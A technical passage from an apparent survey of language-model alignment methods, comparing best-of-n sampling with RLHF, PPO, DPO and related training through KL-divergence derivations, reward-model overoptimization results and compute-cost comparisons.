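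*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) tested HPO, a method that uses hindsight to judge each of an agent's steps. HPO did better with hindsight from a fixed set of successful attempts than with hindsight from the agent's new attempts. If the agent fails every time, its new attempts contain no success to learn from, whereas the fixed set always does. The fixed set also supplies information the agent may not have, so the two versions weren't compared on equal data.

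These results count against the simple form of the forecast. A longer task may widen the difference between judging and writing, but it also makes success rarer, and online training needs some successes to learn from. The forecast might hold for tasks that the starting policy can sometimes complete, or when the reward also covers intermediate steps.

Evidence from outside language models fits the other half of the prediction, that offline training should do well when tasks are short. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that offline reinforcement learning generally improved with more data on simulated tasks with 2 cubes or 16 buttons, which are shorter than its main tasks with 8 cubes or 20 buttons. The parallel with two-word summaries is loose, because the shorter tasks are also easier and the methods learn from recorded actions instead of preference pairs.

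A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would keep to summarization, use the same human labels for both methods, and raise the length limit in steps from two words to several hundred. Much recent work on agents instead tests how far offline training can go, because fresh attempts use a lot of resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of the agent's own earlier attempts, scored by a stronger model. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) builds its pairs from expert demonstrations. On τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools, its training steps took 1.6 times as long as those of supervised fine-tuning, while GRPO's took 13.6 times as long. The paper acknowledges that its method can't learn about situations the experts never encountered, and recommends it when the demonstrations cover the important decisions.

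## Best-of-n sampling compared with training

Training on newly sampled responses takes a lot of compute, which best-of-n avoids by leaving the policy untrained. If the reward model is accurate, simple formulas give the win rate and KL divergence of best-of-n, and its trade-off between the two is close to the best that any trained policy could achieve. Theory therefore predicts that best-of-n and well-optimized RLHF will perform about equally well at the same KL divergence.

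### Win rate and KL divergence from ranks alone

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response from the reference policy, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the largest $u$. This largest value is below a given $u$ when all $n$ values are, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$.

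A response at position $u$ beats a new response from the reference policy with probability $u$. Averaging over the best-of-n density gives the win rate:

$$\int_0^1 u\cdot nu^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Symmetry gives the same answer. Each of the $n+1$ responses (the $n$ candidates and the opponent's response) is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$.

The reference policy has a density of 1 everywhere, so the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the best-of-n density. The average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, which gives

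$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=4$, the win rate is 0.80 and the divergence is 0.636 nats. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, and people may disagree with them.

### Why the divergence formula is only an upper bound

Researchers long treated the second formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the true divergence can be lower than the formula gives but never higher. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The true divergence is therefore 0.459 nats at $n=4$ and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$.

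The formula fails here because the same response can be drawn more than once. We can represent each response as a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length is its reference probability, with better responses further to the right. Best-of-$n$ is then equivalent to picking $n$ random points and keeping the rightmost. The formula is exact for the position of that point, but the user sees only which segment it landed in. Discarding the exact position can reduce the divergence but not increase it.

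For long answers, the correction is usually tiny. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is less than 0.0005 nats for $n=16$ and δ of one in a million. The correction matters more for questions with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high even when $n$ was about 20. Any published plots that used the formula for such prompts made best-of-n look worse than it was.

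### The best possible trade-off

To see how much best-of-n wastes, we can find the policy with the lowest KL divergence for a given win rate. This is the shared objective with $u$ as the reward, so the optimum multiplies the reference density by $e^{cu}$, where $c=1/\beta$. Its density, win rate $W$ and divergence are

$$p(u)=\frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1},\qquad W=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac1c,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=cW+\log\frac{c}{e^c-1}.$$

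Setting $W=0.8$ gives $c\approx4.80$. The divergence is then $3.841-3.224=0.617$ nats, about 3% less than best-of-4 uses. The same calculation for other values of $n$ gives:

| n | Win rate | Divergence of best-of-n | Lowest possible divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 1.833 |
| 128 | 0.992 | 3.860 | 3.860 |

Best-of-n is therefore almost optimal for win rate. It can do noticeably worse on average reward, because it uses only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are.

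*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses. Their reference probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5%, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 returns the middle response 54% of the time because it outranks the most common one, even though its reward is only slightly higher. The average reward is 0.42, and the divergence from the reference distribution is 1.23 nats. The RLHF optimum with the same average reward returns the middle response 17% of the time and has a divergence of only 0.76 nats.

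Soft best-of-n corrects this by choosing among the $n$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. The temperature λ plays the role of β. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with λ fixed and $n$ growing, it approaches the RLHF optimum at β = λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence between that optimum and the soft best-of-n policy is at most

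$$\frac1n\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

This guarantee is useful when λ is large. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 takes about 140 samples at λ = 0.5, but about 550,000 at λ = 0.1.

### When best-of-n and RLHF become the same

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n approaches the RLHF optimum as responses get longer. They assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. For responses of $m$ tokens and a budget of δ nats per token, they set $n=e^{m\delta}$ and show that

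$$\frac1m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\big)\to0.$$

Suppose that half the tokens a model writes are good and the reward counts the good ones. The RLHF optimum makes each token somewhat more likely to be good. Picking the best of many samples also raises the share of good tokens throughout the response, so the two methods give similar responses. For responses of 1,000 tokens, best-of-128 averages about 541 good tokens, and the RLHF optimum at the same KL divergence averages about 544.

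Those figures are close, but the theorem concerns much larger values of $n$. Raising the share of good tokens to 60% would take more than 500 million samples. With a fixed $n$, the budget per token shrinks to zero as responses get longer, and both policies barely differ from the reference policy per token. The agreement is also only per token, so two policies can have an easily noticeable total divergence of 5 nats that averages only 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

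Numerical experiments suggest that best-of-n can be close to the RLHF optimum well before the limit. Yang and colleagues found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats between the two for every $n$ up to 1,000, using random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs. With fewer than 10 outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats, but that bound is large compared with the divergences in the table above.

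The assumption of independent tokens is clearly false for language. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, October 2026) replaces it with a Markov chain, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The same limit holds, but the reward must still be a sum of local scores, each covering neighbouring stretches of text. A penalty for repetition has this form, but a reward for correct proofs does not, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

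They also worked out when the two policies are identical for a single choice. If the reward is continuous, this happens only when it has a fixed maximum and the shortfall below that maximum follows an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is $s$, best-of-n is the RLHF optimum at $\beta=s/(n-1)$. For other reward distributions the policies differ, sometimes by very little.

### RL spends far more KL divergence

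If PPO reached the optimum of the shared objective, it would achieve at least as much reward as best-of-n at the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that PPO achieved much less.

A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each small reward model, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the large one. With $d$ again for the square root of the KL divergence, the true scores followed two different curves:

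$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, with best-of-n peaking at $d=a/2b$ and RL at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so RL can keep improving to a much larger divergence. If $a/b$ were 4 for both methods, best-of-n would peak at a divergence of 4 nats and RL at about 400. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the RL curve to DPO.

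The best-of-n curve also predicted new results accurately. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-n up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. However, they found the formula by trying several forms and did not derive it from the shared objective.

These results are consistent with the theorems about the RLHF optimum. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the reward didn't discourage changes that increased divergence without improving the score. Suppose a policy starts every answer with an opening that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, and changes nothing else. Its divergence is 4.6 nats, the same as best-of-270, but its reward may be unchanged. Best-of-n avoids this because it makes a response more or less likely only according to its score.

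Adding a KL penalty let PPO reach a higher score from the small reward model at a given divergence, as the shared objective predicts, but it did not measurably improve the true score at that divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. The team used mostly default PPO settings and warned that this result may be sensitive to them.

KL divergence is still the right scale for measuring how well a method optimizes the shared objective, because the objective includes it. But it is a poor scale for comparing how much two methods have optimized against a reward model, and Gao and colleagues advise against that use. When they instead plotted the true score against the small reward model's score, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak true score.

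This also weakens the case for using best-of-128 as a proxy for PPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their dialogue experiment. Best-of-128 is close to the optimum for its KL divergence, but PPO can move further from the starting model, and PPO's best result in this study was better.

### What errors in the reward model do

An optimal trade-off between KL divergence and a reward model's score helps users only as far as the score is right. Suppose a reference policy gives these three kinds of response:

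- 89% are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5 and the same score.
- 10% are good, with a true reward of 1 and a score just below 1.
- 1% are worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them a score of 1.

The reward model is right about 99% of the responses, yet best-of-n increasingly finds the exceptions:

| n | Worthless responses returned | Average score | Average true reward |
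|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this pattern into a general bound. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $C$ measure how poorly the reference policy covers some better policy, as the average ratio of the better policy's probability to the reference's over the better policy's own responses. The shortfall of best-of-n in average true reward is then at most of order

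$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. The first term falls as more samples make a good response more likely to turn up. The second rises because best-of-n can make any response up to $n$ times as likely as before, including those that the reward model overrates.

With $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, both terms equal 0.1 at $n=100$. At $n=10{,}000$ the second term is 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is about 0.03 here. Best-of-n can fail to reach this limit even with the best choice of $n$. It reaches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if the better policy never makes any response much more likely than the reference policy does.

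InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, applies the chi-squared penalty used in χPO to sampling. It accepts a candidate with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Drawing more candidates then makes the sampling more accurate without making the selection more extreme. On GSM8K with a public reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not collapse.

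Soft best-of-n also makes the selection less extreme. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Average reward or win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026), Sriraman and Block reached a more favourable conclusion, that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithm. Both results are correct, because Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward, while Sriraman and Block use the win rate against the reference policy.

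The difference shows up when a few responses are exceptionally good. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worth 1 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-16 finds an exceptional response less than 2% of the time:

| n | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.941 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.999 |

A developer who cares about average reward has a strong reason to draw 1,000 samples, but with an imperfect reward model, this creates many chances to pick an overrated response. Best-of-16 already achieves nearly the highest possible win rate, so a developer who measures by win rate can use a modest $n$ and reduce that risk.

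The two papers also measure the reward model's error differently. Sriraman and Block use the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, which I'll write as $\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}$. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not this share, and it does not change which response best-of-n picks either. Their bound on the shortfall in win rate is of order

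$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pair}}}+E,$$

where $E$ is roughly the part of the better policy's probability that lies more than $n$ times above the reference's. No method can guarantee much less.

For the benchmarks that compare PPO and DPO, win rate is usually the relevant measure. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the two criteria coincide, and a well-chosen $n$ is optimal under both. The theorem describes how quickly results improve as reward models become very accurate, but it is not very informative about the reward models that developers use now. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models misranked about a quarter of new chat pairs. An error that large makes the first term exceed 1 at $n=3$, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

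Best-of-n still gets worse under either criterion when $n$ is too large. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many responses and returning a random one from the top $1/M$. Drawing more samples then does no harm, because no response can become more than about $M$ times as likely as under the reference policy. They also show that the chi-squared method can do much worse than this one on win rate.

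Beirami and colleagues had studied almost the same policy, which they obtained by sampling until a response passed a threshold, and found it worse than best-of-n at a given KL divergence. At a win rate of 0.80, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | KL divergence | Largest increase in any response's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible KL divergence | 0.617 | 4.8 times |
| Best-of-4 | 0.636 | 4 times |
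| Random choice from the top 40% | 0.916 | 2.5 times |

The two columns rank the policies in opposite orders. If the reward model's mistakes are among its highest scores, the last column gives an upper limit on how often users see them, and that limit is highest for the policy with the best KL trade-off. A policy that is optimal for the shared objective can therefore be the worst of the three when the reward model is wrong.

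### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several methods train a policy to match the best-of-n distribution, so that each answer needs one sample instead of $n$. In theory, this is another case of the shared objective. If the reward is $(n-1)\log u$ and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference density by $u^{n-1}$, which gives exactly the best-of-n distribution.

*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how these methods differ. BOND (Sessa and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the Jeffreys divergence, which combines the KL divergences in both directions. BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues, 2024) compares the best and worst of $n$ responses with an objective similar to IPO's. Another method estimates how the reward is distributed and trains the policy on the result.

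The link to IPO implies that IPO and BoNBoN would perform almost identically if both were optimized exactly at matched settings. IPO's reward is the probability of winning, so if the judge always prefers the higher score and the comparison responses come from the reference policy, its optimum has the lowest KL divergence of any policy with the same win rate. At β ≈ 0.21 that win rate is 0.80, the same as for a perfect imitation of best-of-4, and the KL divergence is 0.617 nats for IPO and 0.636 nats for best-of-4. A substantial gap between BoNBoN and IPO would therefore have to come from the samples, the training or the settings.

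A policy trained to imitate best-of-n sampling learns the reward model's mistakes along with its good choices. Unlike best-of-n sampling, it also requires retraining if the reward model is later replaced.

Bagirov and colleagues take the opposite approach and train a model so that best-of-k works better on it afterwards. Each response gets credit for the best score in every group of $k$ that contains it. If three responses score 0, 0.5 and 1 and the goal is best-of-2, their credits are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67, so training does not favour the middle response over the worst. On programming tasks, this method raised the expected best score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

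They had a reason to want such a method. Ordinary GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model better at first attempts but worse when it had many:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| CodeContests | 128 | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | 21.1% | 26.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 128 | 51.0% | 49.3% |

A problem counts as solved here if any attempt passes its tests, so this is best-of-n with a perfect judge. With equal numbers of attempts, RL was ahead at one sample and behind at 128. The losses at 128 are small but consistent with the drop in output variety that the team measured. The reward also mattered a great deal. When GRPO rewarded only programs that passed every test, instead of giving credit for each test, first-attempt accuracy on CodeContests fell to 9.2%.

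### Counting the cost of training

Comparing one answer from a trained model with the best of 16 from an untrained one favours best-of-n by ignoring its extra inference compute, while comparing single answers favours RL by ignoring the compute used in training. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, for example, best-of-128 used 128 times as many samples per answer as DPO. A fair comparison should count both training and inference compute, and its result depends on how many prompts the developer expects to serve.

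Bhatnagar (November 2026) worked this out for image generation in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, which compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained by Flow-GRPO, a method that applies GRPO to image models. The reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt describes. The study used 398 new prompts and counted an image as correct if it passed checks by both a detector and a vision-language model.

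| Images per prompt | Who picks | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | 41.2% | 68.0% |
| 16 | another vision-language model | 58.8% | 77.8% |

At equal numbers of images, RL was well ahead. A single RL image also beat best-of-16 by 9.3 points in a test that Bhatnagar had specified before generating any test images. A perfect picker would have needed about 7.5 base images to match one RL image. At least one of 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker missed many of the correct images.

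Human checks found a smaller gap. People judged the best-of-16 image correct for 70.4% of prompts and the RL image correct for 75.9%, and a second check found a gap of 6.5 points. On the images from the first check, the gap was 10.8 points by the detector's scores, about twice the human gap, while the vision-language judge's scores put best-of-16 ahead by 0.5 points. The detector resembles the reward used in RL, and the vision-language judge resembles the picker used in best-of-16, so each favored the method optimized against a similar model. The same bias could affect any comparison of PPO with best-of-n that relies on one reward model.

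The average also combines two very different results. On the 319 prompts that did not ask for a position, best-of-16 was about level with RL. On the 79 prompts that did, such as those asking for one object to the left of another, it was 37 points behind in the first human check. A person who looked through eight base-model images per prompt found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, while a single RL image was correct for 92%.

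Best-of-16 used about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image with the RL-trained model. Bhatnagar calculated that this difference offsets every 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training after about 134,000 prompts. Flow-GRPO reports using about 2,000 GPU-hours, which puts the break-even point near 267,000 prompts. Below that number, best-of-16 uses less compute in total, and it gives similar quality for prompts that don't specify positions.

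The study also allows a rough test of the closed-form optimum. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct image by $e^{1/\beta}$ for every prompt. RL raised the odds by a factor of six on average, but the factor varied much more between prompts than chance would explain. Raising the odds by the same factor for every prompt would have given an accuracy of 61.5%, below the RL model's 68.0%. RL improved most on prompts where the base model was weakest.

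The derivation and best-of-n both treat each prompt separately. A trained network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on some layouts can improve its results on others that it rarely got right before. This transfer could explain the large gains on positions, though differences between the training reward and the two judges may also have contributed. The transfer also has limits. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved 3 prompts that the RL model did not, and the RL model solved 20 that the base model did not. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 10 of those 20.
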